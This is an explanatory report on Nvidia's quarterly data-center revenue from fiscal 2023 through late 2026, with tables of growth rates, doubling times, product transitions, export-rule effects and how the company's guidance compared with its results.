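# Nvidia's quarterly data-center revenue since fiscal 2023

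## What is Nvidia's data-center revenue, and how fast has it grown?

Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from $3.75 billion in the quarter that ended on 1 May 2022. It publishes this figure every quarter under the heading "Data Center". Nvidia is an American company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out a very large number of simple calculations at once. It first sold them for computer games, but they also suit training and running AI models. More than nine tenths of Nvidia's sales now go to data centers, the buildings where cloud companies, internet firms and other heavy users keep their computers.

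### What the number includes

Nvidia sells data-center customers chips, complete systems, networking, and some software and services. The systems range up to racks such as the Vera Rubin NVL72, in which 72 GPUs work together as one machine. The networking connects processors through NVLink within a system and through InfiniBand or Ethernet switches between systems. Nvidia's (2025) list of data-center news for a single quarter included a US government supercomputer with 100,000 GPUs and Ethernet switches for Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

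Data-center revenue excludes gaming cards, workstation graphics, and chips for cars and robots. Nvidia merged these into one category called "Edge Computing" in 2026, which did not change the data-center total. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) matched the old categories to the new one across the eight quarters reported under both.

Nvidia's data-center revenue is similar to, but not the same as, the revenue of its Compute & Networking segment. "Data Center" is a market platform, a grouping of sales by the market they serve. Nvidia's formal accounts instead split the company into two reportable segments, "Compute & Networking" and "Graphics". In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, data-center revenue was $51.2 billion and Compute & Networking revenue was $50.9 billion.

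The gap is small, but either figure can be the larger one. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* puts Compute & Networking segment revenue $131 million above data-center revenue in the third quarter of that year and $506 million below it in the fourth. Since the company has only one other segment, Graphics, that segment must have included at least $506 million of the fourth quarter's data-center sales. Data-center revenue rose 27% between those two quarters, while Compute & Networking revenue rose 22%, so anyone comparing figures from different articles should check which number each one uses. Nvidia's own headlines use the market-platform figure for data-center revenue.

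### How the fiscal calendar works

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday of January and is numbered by the year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 ran from 27 January 2025 to 25 January 2026, so it roughly matches calendar 2025. The first quarter covers about February to April, the second May to July, the third August to October, and the fourth November to January. Nvidia reports results three to five weeks after each quarter ends.

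Most of Nvidia's quarters last 13 weeks. According to Our World in Data, every five or six years the fourth quarter has 14 weeks to keep the calendar from drifting. The next 14-week quarter ends on 31 January 2027. All 19 quarters from the start of fiscal 2023 to the third quarter of fiscal 2027 have 13 weeks, so no extra week of sales affects the growth rates below.

### The quarterly series

| Quarter | Ended | Data-center revenue ($ million) | Sequential growth | Year-over-year growth | Share of total revenue |
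|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Q1 FY2023 | 1 May 2022 | 3,750 | +15% | +83% | 45% |
| Q2 FY2023 | 31 Jul 2022 | 3,806 | +1% | +61% | 57% |
| Q3 FY2023 | 30 Oct 2022 | 3,833 | +1% | +31% | 65% |
| Q4 FY2023 | 29 Jan 2023 | 3,616 | −6% | +11% | 60% |
| Q1 FY2024 | 30 Apr 2023 | 4,284 | +18% | +14% | 60% |
| Q2 FY2024 | 30 Jul 2023 | 10,323 | +141% | +171% | 76% |
| Q3 FY2024 | 29 Oct 2023 | 14,514 | +41% | +279% | 80% |
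| Q4 FY2024 | 28 Jan 2024 | 18,404 | +27% | +409% | 83% |
| Q1 FY2025 | 28 Apr 2024 | 22,563 | +23% | +427% | 87% |
| Q2 FY2025 | 28 Jul 2024 | 26,272 | +16% | +154% | 87% |
| Q3 FY2025 | 27 Oct 2024 | 30,771 | +17% | +112% | 88% |
| Q4 FY2025 | 26 Jan 2025 | 35,580 | +16% | +93% | 90% |
| Q1 FY2026 | 27 Apr 2025 | 39,112 | +10% | +73% | 89% |
| Q2 FY2026 | 27 Jul 2025 | 41,096 | +5% | +56% | 88% |
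| Q3 FY2026 | 26 Oct 2025 | 51,215 | +25% | +66% | 90% |
| Q4 FY2026 | 25 Jan 2026 | 62,314 | +22% | +75% | 91% |
| Q1 FY2027 | 26 Apr 2026 | 75,246 | +21% | +92% | 92% |
| Q2 FY2027 | 26 Jul 2026 | 89,023 | +18% | +117% | 93% |
| Q3 FY2027 | 25 Oct 2026 | about 107,600 | +21% | +110% | 93% |

The revenue figures from fiscal 2025 to the second quarter of fiscal 2027 come from Nvidia's quarterly trend sheet for investors. The earlier figures come from documents the company issued at the time. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2022) gives the second and third quarters of fiscal 2023, and Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on First Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results* gives the first and fourth quarters of that year and the first quarter of fiscal 2024. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results* gives the jump to $10.3 billion in that quarter, and the fourth-quarter commentary gives the third and fourth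 quarters of fiscal 2024. The quarterly figures add up to Nvidia's published annual totals of $15,005 million for fiscal 2023 and $47,525 million for fiscal 2024.

Some early growth rates need figures from before the series begins. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA reports strong data center sales* gives both growth rates for the first quarter of fiscal 2023. The 61% year-over-year growth in the second quarter is calculated from a year-earlier figure of $2.37 billion in Tickergate's *NVIDIA (NVDA) Revenue & Revenue Breakdown*.

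Some financial data sites show much larger numbers for the same dates. For example, Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* lists data-center revenue of $146.55 billion at 27 July 2025, which is the sum of the latest four quarters. Revenue for that quarter alone was $41.1 billion.

### Working out the growth rates

Sequential growth compares a quarter with the one immediately before it. For the latest quarter that is 107.6 ÷ 89.0 = 1.21, or growth of 21%. Year-over-year growth compares it with the same quarter a year earlier: 107.6 ÷ 51.2 = 2.10, or growth of 110%. (Nvidia's headline gives the latest figure only to the nearest $0.1 billion, but that is too little to shift either percentage.)

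Multiplying the last four sequential ratios together gives the year-over-year ratio:

1.217 × 1.208 × 1.183 × 1.209 = 2.10

Year-over-year growth fell from 117% to 110% in the latest quarter, even though sequential growth rose from 18% to 21%. The annual rate fell because it compounds the last four quarters of sequential growth, and the latest quarter's 21% replaced the 25% from autumn 2025.

### The shape of the series

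Quarterly data-center revenue was flat in fiscal 2023, staying between $3.6 billion and $3.8 billion and ending the year slightly lower than it began. Year-over-year growth was 83% in the first quarter and still positive in the fourth, because revenue had climbed throughout the previous year.

Data-center revenue rose modestly in the spring of 2023, then jumped from $4.3 billion to $10.3 billion the next quarter. That 141% increase is the highest quarterly growth rate in the series, and no later quarter has come near it. Year-over-year growth kept rising for three more quarters and peaked at 427% in the first quarter of fiscal 2025, the last quarter whose year-earlier comparison predated the jump. The next quarter, revenue grew another 16%, but year-over-year growth fell to 154% because the comparison was now with $10.3 billion instead of $4.3 billion.

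Growth then slowed, and by the second quarter of fiscal 2026 it was down to 5% sequentially and 56% year over year, the lowest since the jump. Revenue still rose in each of those quarters. The only decline in the series was 6%, at the end of fiscal 2023.

The slowdown ended in the following quarter. Data-center revenue has grown by between 18% and 25% in each of the last five quarters, and its annual growth rate rose from 56% to 117% before easing to 110%. Quarterly revenue more than doubled within a year from a base of $41 billion, faster than it had grown from a base of $26 billion.

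### Doubling times

A doubling time puts growth over periods of different lengths on one scale. The formula is:

doubling time = months elapsed × ln 2 ÷ ln(end ÷ start)

Data-center revenue doubled about every nine months on average between its low point, $3,616 million in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2023, and the latest quarter. It grew 29.8-fold over those 15 quarters, which is 4.9 doublings in 45 months, or an average of 25% growth per quarter.

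The nine-month figure is correct but somewhat flattering, because it starts at the lowest quarter in the series and takes in the whole of the 2023 jump. Moving the start back by a single quarter lengthens the doubling time to ten months. Other starting points give longer ones still:

| Period | Revenue multiplied by | Doubling time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Q4 FY2023 to Q3 FY2027 (from the low) | 29.8 | 9.2 months |
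| Q1 FY2023 to Q3 FY2027 (whole series) | 28.7 | 11.2 months |
| Q2 FY2024 to Q3 FY2027 (after the jump) | 10.4 | 11.5 months |
| Year to Q1 FY2025 (fastest year) | 5.3 | 5.0 months |
| Year to Q2 FY2026 (slowest year since the jump) | 1.6 | 18.6 months |
| Year to Q3 FY2027 (latest year) | 2.1 | 11.2 months |

The fairest short summary is probably that Nvidia's quarterly data-center revenue has taken a bit under a year to double. That holds for the series as a whole, for the period since the jump and for the latest year, though the pace within that time varied by a factor of almost four. Three more doublings would take the quarterly figure to about $860 billion, but past growth doesn't show whether customers could or would pay that.

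### Percentages, dollars and logarithmic charts

People disagree about whether Nvidia's growth is speeding up or slowing down largely because they look at the same revenue figures in different units.

Data-center revenue rose by between $3.5 billion and $4.8 billion in each of the seven quarters from the third quarter of fiscal 2024 to the first quarter of fiscal 2026. These increases form close to a straight line on an ordinary chart, but sequential growth fell from 41% to 10% because each one came on top of a larger base.

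In the last five quarters the percentages have been fairly steady and the dollar increases have grown:

| Quarter | Increase over previous quarter | Sequential growth |
|---|---:|---:|
| Q3 FY2026 | $10.1 billion | 25% |
| Q4 FY2026 | $11.1 billion | 22% |
| Q1 FY2027 | $12.9 billion | 21% |
| Q2 FY2027 | $13.8 billion | 18% |
| Q3 FY2027 | $18.6 billion | 21% |

The latest increase alone slightly exceeds all the data-center revenue of the fourth quarter of fiscal 2024.

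On a logarithmic chart, equal percentage increases take up equal height, so a rise from $5 billion to $10 billion looks as tall as one from $50 billion to $100 billion. Constant percentage growth makes a straight line. Plotted this way, Nvidia's quarterly data-center revenue is flat through fiscal 2023, jumps in mid-2023, rises less and less steeply until mid-2025, and then climbs more steeply in a nearly straight line.

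Whether the 2023 jump or the latest quarter's increase looks bigger depends on the chart's scale. On an ordinary chart that runs from zero to $107.6 billion, the 2023 jump takes up about 6% of the height and the latest increase 17%. On a logarithmic chart that runs from the fiscal 2023 low to the latest quarter, the 2023 jump takes up 26% and the latest increase 6%. The logarithmic chart is better for judging the pace of growth, since equal slopes mean equal growth rates, but the dollar increases are a better guide to how much additional money customers have to find each quarter.

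### Share of Nvidia's total revenue

Data centers' share of Nvidia's revenue rose from 45% in the first quarter of fiscal 2023 to 93% in the latest quarter. The early part of that rise came mostly from a drop in gaming revenue, which fell from $3.6 billion to $1.6 billion between the first and third quarters of fiscal 2023 and reduced total revenue. Data-center revenue grew by only 2% over those six months, but its share of the total rose to 65%.

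Data centers' share of Nvidia's revenue rose from mid-2023 because data-center sales grew faster than sales in its other businesses. Revenue from those other businesses rose from $4.5 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2023 to about $8.2 billion in the latest quarter, while data-center revenue grew almost 29-fold.

As a result, Nvidia's total revenue can now stand in for its data-center revenue, which it couldn't at the start. In the first quarter of fiscal 2024, total revenue fell 13% from a year earlier while data-center revenue rose 14%. In the latest quarter, total revenue grew 103% and data-center revenue grew 110%.

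## What caused the jumps and the slowdowns?

Since early 2023, Nvidia's data-center revenue has mostly depended on how much hardware its suppliers could make, because customers usually wanted more than they could supply. The main exception came in mid-2025, when a US export rule blocked sales of chips that Nvidia had already built or ordered. Demand was also weak for part of fiscal 2023, before the boom.

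### The flat quarters of fiscal 2023

Several factors kept quarterly data-center revenue near $3.8 billion. In the summer of 2022, supply-chain disruptions held sales somewhat below Nvidia's expectations. In late August, the US government began requiring licences to export the A100, then Nvidia's main AI chip, and its successor, the H100, to China. Nvidia warned that about $400 million of sales that quarter were at risk, but it made up most of the loss by selling Chinese customers alternative products that the rules allowed. In the winter, revenue fell 6% as some cloud companies paused to rework their building plans, according to chief financial officer Colette Kress.

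The H100, the first chip of the Hopper generation, was already on sale by then. In the January 2023 quarter, its second on the market, it brought in much more revenue than the A100, yet total data-center revenue fell. At first, H100 sales mostly replaced A100 sales.

### ChatGPT and the Hopper ramp

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but Nvidia's revenue didn't jump until the quarter from May to July 2023. Customers first had to decide to build, find data-center space and place orders. Nvidia then had to get the chips made, which takes several months, and it doesn't record a sale until about when it delivers the product. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, said in February 2023 that the previous two or three months had changed the company's outlook for the year. In May, Kress said Nvidia had secured substantially more supply for the second half.

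Packaging limited H100 production more than any other step. In an H100, the processor and several stacks of fast memory are mounted side by side on a thin layer of silicon, using a process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC calls CoWoS. In September 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company could meet only about 80% of customers' demand for CoWoS and expected the shortage to last about 18 months.

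In its commentary on the July 2023 quarter, Nvidia attributed the jump mainly to sales of Hopper systems for large language models and other generative AI. Compute revenue rose 157% from the previous quarter. Networking revenue rose 85%, mostly from the InfiniBand links used in the same installations.

The best evidence that supply was limiting revenue comes from the following winter. China and other restricted destinations had been providing 20–25% of data-center revenue when the US tightened its export rules in October 2023. China's share dropped to a mid-single-digit percentage in the January 2024 quarter, but total data-center revenue rose 27% because sales to other customers more than made up for the loss.

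The steady dollar increases of fiscal 2025 also look more like the result of growing production than of growing demand, though they don't prove it. TSMC planned to at least double its CoWoS capacity during 2024. Nvidia also moved customers to the H200, a Hopper chip with more and faster memory, whose sales reached "double-digit billions" of dollars in the October 2024 quarter.

### The Blackwell transition

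Nvidia announced Blackwell, Hopper's successor, in March 2024, but didn't sell it in volume until the quarter from November 2024 to January 2025. A design flaw caused part of the delay. Too few of the chips produced were usable, so Nvidia changed one of the masks, the templates used to print circuits onto silicon. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, later said the flaw was entirely the company's fault.

Blackwell's delay barely shows in quarterly revenue because customers kept buying Hopper. Data-center revenue grew 16–17% in each of the last three quarters of fiscal 2025. Blackwell brought in $11.0 billion in the fourth quarter, after Nvidia had told investors in August to expect "several billion". All other data-center revenue fell from about $30.8 billion to $24.6 billion that quarter, so more than half of Blackwell's first sales replaced sales of older products.

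Blackwell also changed what Nvidia sold. Hopper customers typically bought a board with eight GPUs, which a server maker built into a machine. Nvidia's main Blackwell product was the GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack with 72 GPUs, 36 central processors and the switches that connect them. More of each data center's budget therefore went to Nvidia, but the racks were harder to build. On the call transcribed in FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Huang said Nvidia had to reinvent its supply chain and redistribute its software to make the racks.

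By the April 2025 quarter, Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue, or about $24 billion. Blackwell Ultra, an improved version that fit into much the same racks, followed within months. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 call puts the newer GB300 systems at two-thirds of Blackwell revenue in the October quarter. All Hopper products brought in only about $2 billion that quarter.

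### The H20 and China

The H20 was a reduced-performance Hopper chip that Nvidia designed mainly for China after the October 2023 rules. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence for export to China. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and couldn't ship another $2.5 billion.

Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to use. The charge reduced profit, not revenue, and was separate from the $2.5 billion in sales lost that quarter. According to Nvidia's results for the following quarter, the April quarter's gross margin was 61.0% with the H20 items and 71.3% without them. On revenue of $44.1 billion, that difference comes to about $4.5 billion, which matches the charge.

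The larger loss came in the July quarter. Nvidia said its revenue forecast for the quarter would have been about $8.0 billion higher without the export limits. It sold no H20s to customers in China that quarter, though it sold about $650 million of them to a customer elsewhere. Data-center revenue grew only 5%, even though Nvidia reported that the Blackwell portion grew 17%.

| Data-center revenue ($ billion) | Q1 FY2026 | Q2 FY2026 | Growth |
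|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As reported | 39.1 | 41.1 | 5% |
| Leaving out all H20 sales | 34.5 | 40.4 | 17% |
| Adding back the lost H20 sales | 41.6 | 49.1 | 18% |

Either adjustment removes the slowdown. Adding back the lost sales would also raise growth in the April quarter from 10% to 17%, in line with the quarters before it. The last row assumes that Nvidia could have delivered all the H20s in those lost sales without making less of anything else. That is plausible for the April quarter, when Nvidia already had much of the stock, but less certain for July.

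Sales to China didn't recover when the US government later allowed some H20 exports. Nvidia left those sales out of its forecast for the October 2025 quarter and sold only about $50 million of H20s. In Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025), Kress said that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. A rebound in Chinese sales therefore didn't cause the 25% jump in data-center revenue that quarter. The increase would have been slightly larger if H20 sales were excluded from both that quarter and the previous one.

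The US later licensed some exports of the more powerful H200. In the July 2026 quarter, these made up less than 1% of data-center revenue, or under $890 million, and Kress said they lowered Nvidia's overall gross margin, according to FactSet's transcript. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 again assumes no data-center compute sales to China. China has gone from a fifth or more of data-center revenue to almost nothing, so further restrictions could hardly reduce current sales, while a reopening could increase them.

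### The acceleration and Vera Rubin

Data-center revenue rose from $51.2 billion in the October 2025 quarter to $89.0 billion in the July 2026 quarter without a new chip generation. Nvidia mainly shipped more Blackwell systems. Huang attributed the demand to AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. He estimated that they use 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using a model directly. Nvidia also supported purchases by financing some customers.

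Supply still limited growth. In August 2026 Kress said customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling in the next fiscal year, while Nvidia expected enough supply for about 70% growth. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the company had raised its supply estimate to support about 75% growth by November. Memory was scarce and increasingly expensive, and Huang said customers often had to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead.

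Nvidia bought supplies far in advance. Its inventory grew from $15 billion in July 2025 to $32 billion a year later, partly to prepare for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Its commitments to suppliers then rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing.

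Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin in August 2026 and expected it to supply about 20% of data-center revenue in the October quarter. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion that quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), or 19% of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue.

Vera Rubin brought in about $20 billion, which was about as much as planned, since Nvidia's forecast implied 20% of about $101 billion in data-center revenue. Its share fell slightly short of 20% because older products did better than expected. The forecast implied that their revenue would fall from $89 billion to about $81 billion, but they brought in about $88 billion.

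Vera Rubin brought in almost twice as much revenue in its first quarter as Blackwell did in its own, though Blackwell's revenue was a larger share of a smaller total. According to Kerravala, the large cloud companies brought the new racks into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. The rack design probably helped, since Vera Rubin is the third generation of Nvidia's 72-GPU systems.

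Nvidia doesn't publish a regular breakdown by chip generation. The figures it has given from time to time, together with the reported Vera Rubin figure, show how quickly one generation replaces another:

| Quarter | Product | Revenue | Share of data-center revenue |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Q3 FY2025 | H200 | at least $10 billion | at least 32% |
| Q4 FY2025 | Blackwell | $11.0 billion | 31% |
| Q1 FY2026 | Blackwell | about $24 billion | about 61% |
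| Q1 FY2026 | H20 | $4.6 billion | 12% |
| Q2 FY2026 | H20, outside China | about $0.65 billion | 1.6% |
| Q3 FY2026 | All Hopper | about $2 billion | about 4% |
| Q3 FY2026 | H20 | about $0.05 billion | 0.1% |
| Q2 FY2027 | H200, to China | under $0.89 billion | under 1% |
| Q3 FY2027 | Vera Rubin | about $20 billion | about 19% |

### More hardware, or more money for each data center?

Revenue can rise because Nvidia ships more equipment, charges more for it, or supplies a larger part of each data center. The company doesn't publish enough to separate these causes exactly. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) notes that it gave neither a shipment count nor an average system price for Vera Rubin.

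The most useful substitute is Nvidia's estimate of how much revenue it can earn per gigawatt of data-center capacity. A gigawatt is roughly the electrical output of a large nuclear reactor. In August 2026 Nvidia estimated about $18 billion per gigawatt for Hopper, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin.

The Vera Rubin figure is higher partly because it covers more kinds of equipment. It includes Nvidia's own central processors, several types of networking and a specialised chip from its partnership with Groq, which designs processors for running AI models quickly. Nvidia has also raised its prices, but the increases only take effect in the quarter that begins in February 2027, so they don't explain any growth so far.

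To convert revenue into capacity, divide it by revenue per gigawatt:

- At the Blackwell figure, $107.6 billion ÷ $25 billion = 4.3 gigawatts.
- At the Vera Rubin figure, $107.6 billion ÷ $40 billion = 2.7 gigawatts.

The latest quarter included sales of both generations, so estimating each separately is more accurate. Vera Rubin's $20 billion would equip 0.5 gigawatts and the remaining $87.6 billion would equip about 3.5 gigawatts, for a total of about 4.0 gigawatts.

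| Quarter | Data-center revenue | Revenue per gigawatt used | Estimated capacity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q4 FY2024 | $18.4 billion | $18 billion | 1.0 GW |
| Q3 FY2026 | $51.2 billion | $25 billion | 2.0 GW |
| Q2 FY2027 | $89.0 billion | $25 billion | 3.6 GW |
| Q3 FY2027 | $107.6 billion | $25 billion and $40 billion | 4.0 GW |

On these estimates, most of the growth since early 2024 came from more capacity. Quarterly revenue rose 5.8-fold, while capacity shipped rose 3.9-fold and revenue per gigawatt rose 1.5-fold. Revenue per gigawatt accounted for a larger share of growth in the latest quarter, when revenue grew 21% and capacity about 12%. This could continue as Vera Rubin replaces Blackwell, because a complete switch would raise revenue by 60% without any increase in capacity shipped.

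The conversion assumes that customers buy everything Nvidia offers for a new data center. Those who use another company's networking or processors spend less with Nvidia per gigawatt, so the same revenue would equip more capacity. Sales of software, spare parts and upgrades make the capacity estimate too high, because they bring in revenue without equipping new capacity. The Vera Rubin estimate may also be slightly low, because the $40 billion includes Groq systems that Nvidia had only just begun to ship. Equipment that Nvidia has sold may wait months for a building or a power connection.

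Nvidia's estimates for specialist AI clouds, often called neoclouds, allow a rough check of the conversion. Kress expected their installed capacity to grow from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 8 gigawatts a year later. At the Blackwell figure, the additional 5 gigawatts would require about $125 billion of Nvidia equipment. Nvidia's sales to neoclouds, businesses and other data-center customers outside the largest cloud and internet companies came to about $120 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027, with one quarter still to come. The conversion therefore gives roughly the right amount, though both figures rely on Nvidia's own numbers.

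The computing power of AI chips appears to have grown faster than Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips from Nvidia and its main rivals had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Nvidia's quarterly data-center revenue grew about 2.6-fold a year over the three years to January 2026. The measures differ because Epoch AI's covers the accumulated chips of several companies, while Nvidia's covers one company's sales in a quarter. But the gap is what one would expect if each new generation of chips provides more computing power per dollar.

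## How close has Nvidia's guidance been to its results?

Nvidia's revenue has exceeded its forecast in 18 of the 19 quarters since the start of fiscal 2023, usually by more than the forecast's stated margin. The exception was the July 2022 quarter, when gaming sales collapsed and revenue fell 17% short.

Nvidia publishes revenue guidance for the next quarter with each set of results, giving a midpoint and a margin, usually 2% either way. The guidance covers the whole company, so comparing it with results shows only indirectly how data-center revenue differed from Nvidia's expectations. The comparison has become more informative as data centers' share of revenue has grown.

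| Quarter | Guidance midpoint ($ million) | Result ($ million) | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q1 FY2023 | 8,100 | 8,288 | +2.3% |
| Q2 FY2023 | 8,100 | 6,704 | −17.2% |
| Q3 FY2023 | 5,900 | 5,931 | +0.5% |
| Q4 FY2023 | 6,000 | 6,051 | +0.9% |
| Q1 FY2024 | 6,500 | 7,192 | +10.6% |
| Q2 FY2024 | 11,000 | 13,507 | +22.8% |
| Q3 FY2024 | 16,000 | 18,120 | +13.3% |
| Q4 FY2024 | 20,000 | 22,103 | +10.5% |
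| Q1 FY2025 | 24,000 | 26,044 | +8.5% |
| Q2 FY2025 | 28,000 | 30,040 | +7.3% |
| Q3 FY2025 | 32,500 | 35,082 | +7.9% |
| Q4 FY2025 | 37,500 | 39,331 | +4.9% |
| Q1 FY2026 | 43,000 | 44,062 | +2.5% |
| Q2 FY2026 | 45,000 | 46,743 | +3.9% |
| Q3 FY2026 | 54,000 | 57,006 | +5.6% |
| Q4 FY2026 | 65,000 | 68,127 | +4.8% |
| Q1 FY2027 | 78,000 | 81,615 | +4.6% |
| Q2 FY2027 | 91,000 | 96,221 | +5.7% |
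| Q3 FY2027 | 108,000 | about 115,800 | +7.2% |

Nvidia published each forecast with its results for the previous quarter. The latest result comes from Nvidia's press release because the full quarterly report is not yet available. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company delayed it after finding material weaknesses in its financial controls.

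### The 2022 shortfall and the 2023 surprise

In May 2022 Nvidia forecast $8.1 billion in revenue for the quarter ending in July, after subtracting about $500 million for lost business in Russia and Covid lockdowns in China. On 8 August it warned investors that revenue would be about $6.7 billion. Gaming revenue had dropped by about $1.6 billion from the previous quarter, more than the $1.4 billion shortfall, as retailers and distributors bought fewer graphics cards. Data-center revenue still rose 1%, so this miss, the worst in the table, is weak evidence about how well Nvidia forecasts data-center sales.

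In May 2023, Nvidia predicted a jump in revenue but badly underestimated its size. It had just reported quarterly revenue of $7.2 billion, and analysts expected about the same for the next quarter. Nvidia forecast $11 billion, and revenue came to $13.5 billion. Its businesses outside data centers had brought in $2.9 billion in the April quarter. If Nvidia expected them to stay at that level, its forecast implied about $8.1 billion for data centers, or growth of 89%. Data-center revenue actually grew 141%, to $10.3 billion. On that assumption, data centers accounted for $2.2 billion of the $2.5 billion error.

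### What regular beats imply

The latest four results were 5–7% above guidance. That looks like a small error, but it is a large one when the forecast is turned into a growth rate:

| Quarter | Guidance midpoint | Sequential growth implied | Actual sequential growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q4 FY2026 | $65 billion | 14% | 20% |
| Q1 FY2027 | $78 billion | 14% | 20% |
| Q2 FY2027 | $91 billion | 11% | 18% |
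| Q3 FY2027 | $108 billion | 12% | 20% |

In November 2025 Nvidia reported 22% growth and issued a forecast that implied 14%. Nvidia (2026) then reported 20% growth in its annual results. The same thing happened in each of the next three quarters, including the July quarter, for which Nvidia (2026) forecast $91 billion. The midpoints of Nvidia's forecasts implied a slowdown four times in a row.

Nvidia's results have now been above the midpoint of its guidance for 17 quarters in a row. If the midpoint were the company's best estimate, results would fall below it about as often as above it. The quarters aren't independent, since nearly all of them were part of the same boom, and Nvidia may have been surprised by its results in 2023. Surprise is a much weaker explanation by 2026, when the company had years of its own errors to learn from and could have raised its forecasts.

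The midpoint is probably better read as a figure that Nvidia is confident of reaching. A shortage encourages that kind of forecast because Nvidia can count the parts that suppliers have firmly promised, and any that arrive early or in addition bring extra revenue. The company also has a reason to avoid disappointing investors.

Over the last eight quarters, results averaged 4.9% above the midpoint of Nvidia's guidance. The smallest margin was 2.5%, in the April 2025 quarter, but it would have been about 8% with the lost H20 sales added back. Adding 5% to the midpoint is a reasonable rule of thumb for now, though it would have made the July 2022 error worse.

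### Guidance and analysts' expectations

A headline that Nvidia "beat expectations" usually refers to the analysts' consensus rather than Nvidia's guidance. The consensus is the average forecast of analysts outside the company, many of them at banks. For the October 2026 quarter, they expected revenue of $109 billion, according to *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026). Revenue was 6% above that forecast and 7% above Nvidia's guidance.

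The consensus forecast was close to Nvidia's guidance because analysts set their forecasts after seeing the company's. In this case they added only about 1% to the guidance midpoint, although adding the 5% by which Nvidia usually exceeds it would have given $113 billion. Beating the consensus therefore shows little more than beating guidance does. The consensus is more useful for judging new guidance, as in May 2023, when Nvidia's forecast was about 50% above what analysts expected.

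### The 14-week quarter

Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter ending on 31 January 2027, or between $126.1 billion and $133.9 billion. Analysts had expected $125 billion, which is below the bottom of that range.

TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), a reprint of the company's announcement, notes that the quarter includes an additional week. Comparing $130 billion directly with the previous quarter's $115.8 billion gives growth of 12%, but that sets 14 weeks of sales against 13. Scaling the forecast to 13 weeks gives:

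130 × 13 ÷ 14 = $120.7 billion

120.7 ÷ 115.8 = 1.04, or growth of 4%

At the midpoint of Nvidia's guidance, weekly revenue would rise from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. If Nvidia beats the midpoint by its usual 5%, growth on the 13-week basis would be about 9%, half the pace of recent quarters.

The calculation assumes that Nvidia sells the same amount every week, which is unlikely to be exactly right while it is increasing production of Vera Rubin. If sales rise through the quarter, the final week brings in more than a fourteenth of the total, and the 13-week figure should be lower. But if suppliers have agreed to deliver a fixed quantity of a scarce part by the end of January, an extra week adds little, and the figure should be higher. The 4% is a rough estimate, but it is closer to the underlying growth rate than 12%.

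The extra week will also inflate year-over-year growth, which would be 91% at the midpoint, or 77% after scaling to 13 weeks. It will make sequential growth in the April 2027 quarter look weaker than it is, because a 13-week quarter will follow a 14-week one.

### The fiscal 2028 outlook

In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, Huang said the forecast of about 70% growth for fiscal 2028 was Nvidia's first guidance a year ahead. He said the company wanted customers, shareholders and suppliers to plan from the same information. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026), Kress reaffirmed the later figure of about 75% on 1 December and noted that it also starts from a higher fiscal 2027 base.

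With the January quarter at its midpoint, the outlook works out as follows:

81.6 + 96.2 + 115.8 + 130.0 = $423.6 billion in fiscal 2027

423.6 × 1.75 = $741 billion in fiscal 2028

Nvidia's two current forecasts imply revenue growth of 4% in one quarter and then, if growth is steady, about 18% in each of the next four. At that rate, quarterly revenue would rise from the 13-week figure of $120.7 billion to about $233 billion by the end of the year, and the year's total would be $741 billion.

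Both forecasts can be right if growth slows only temporarily in the January quarter. In August, Kress expected growth in sales to the largest cloud companies to pick up as the supply of Vera Rubin increased, and Nvidia's price increases take effect at the start of fiscal 2028. Nvidia hasn't said how much of the 75% comes from higher prices. The January forecast may also be cautious, like the ones before it. Beating it by 5% would lower the required growth rate to about 16% a quarter, which still leaves a gap between the two forecasts.

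The annual outlook depends on supply, which Kress expected to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of fiscal 2028. A modest drop in orders would therefore matter less, but a shortage of memory or another component could still keep revenue below the forecast.

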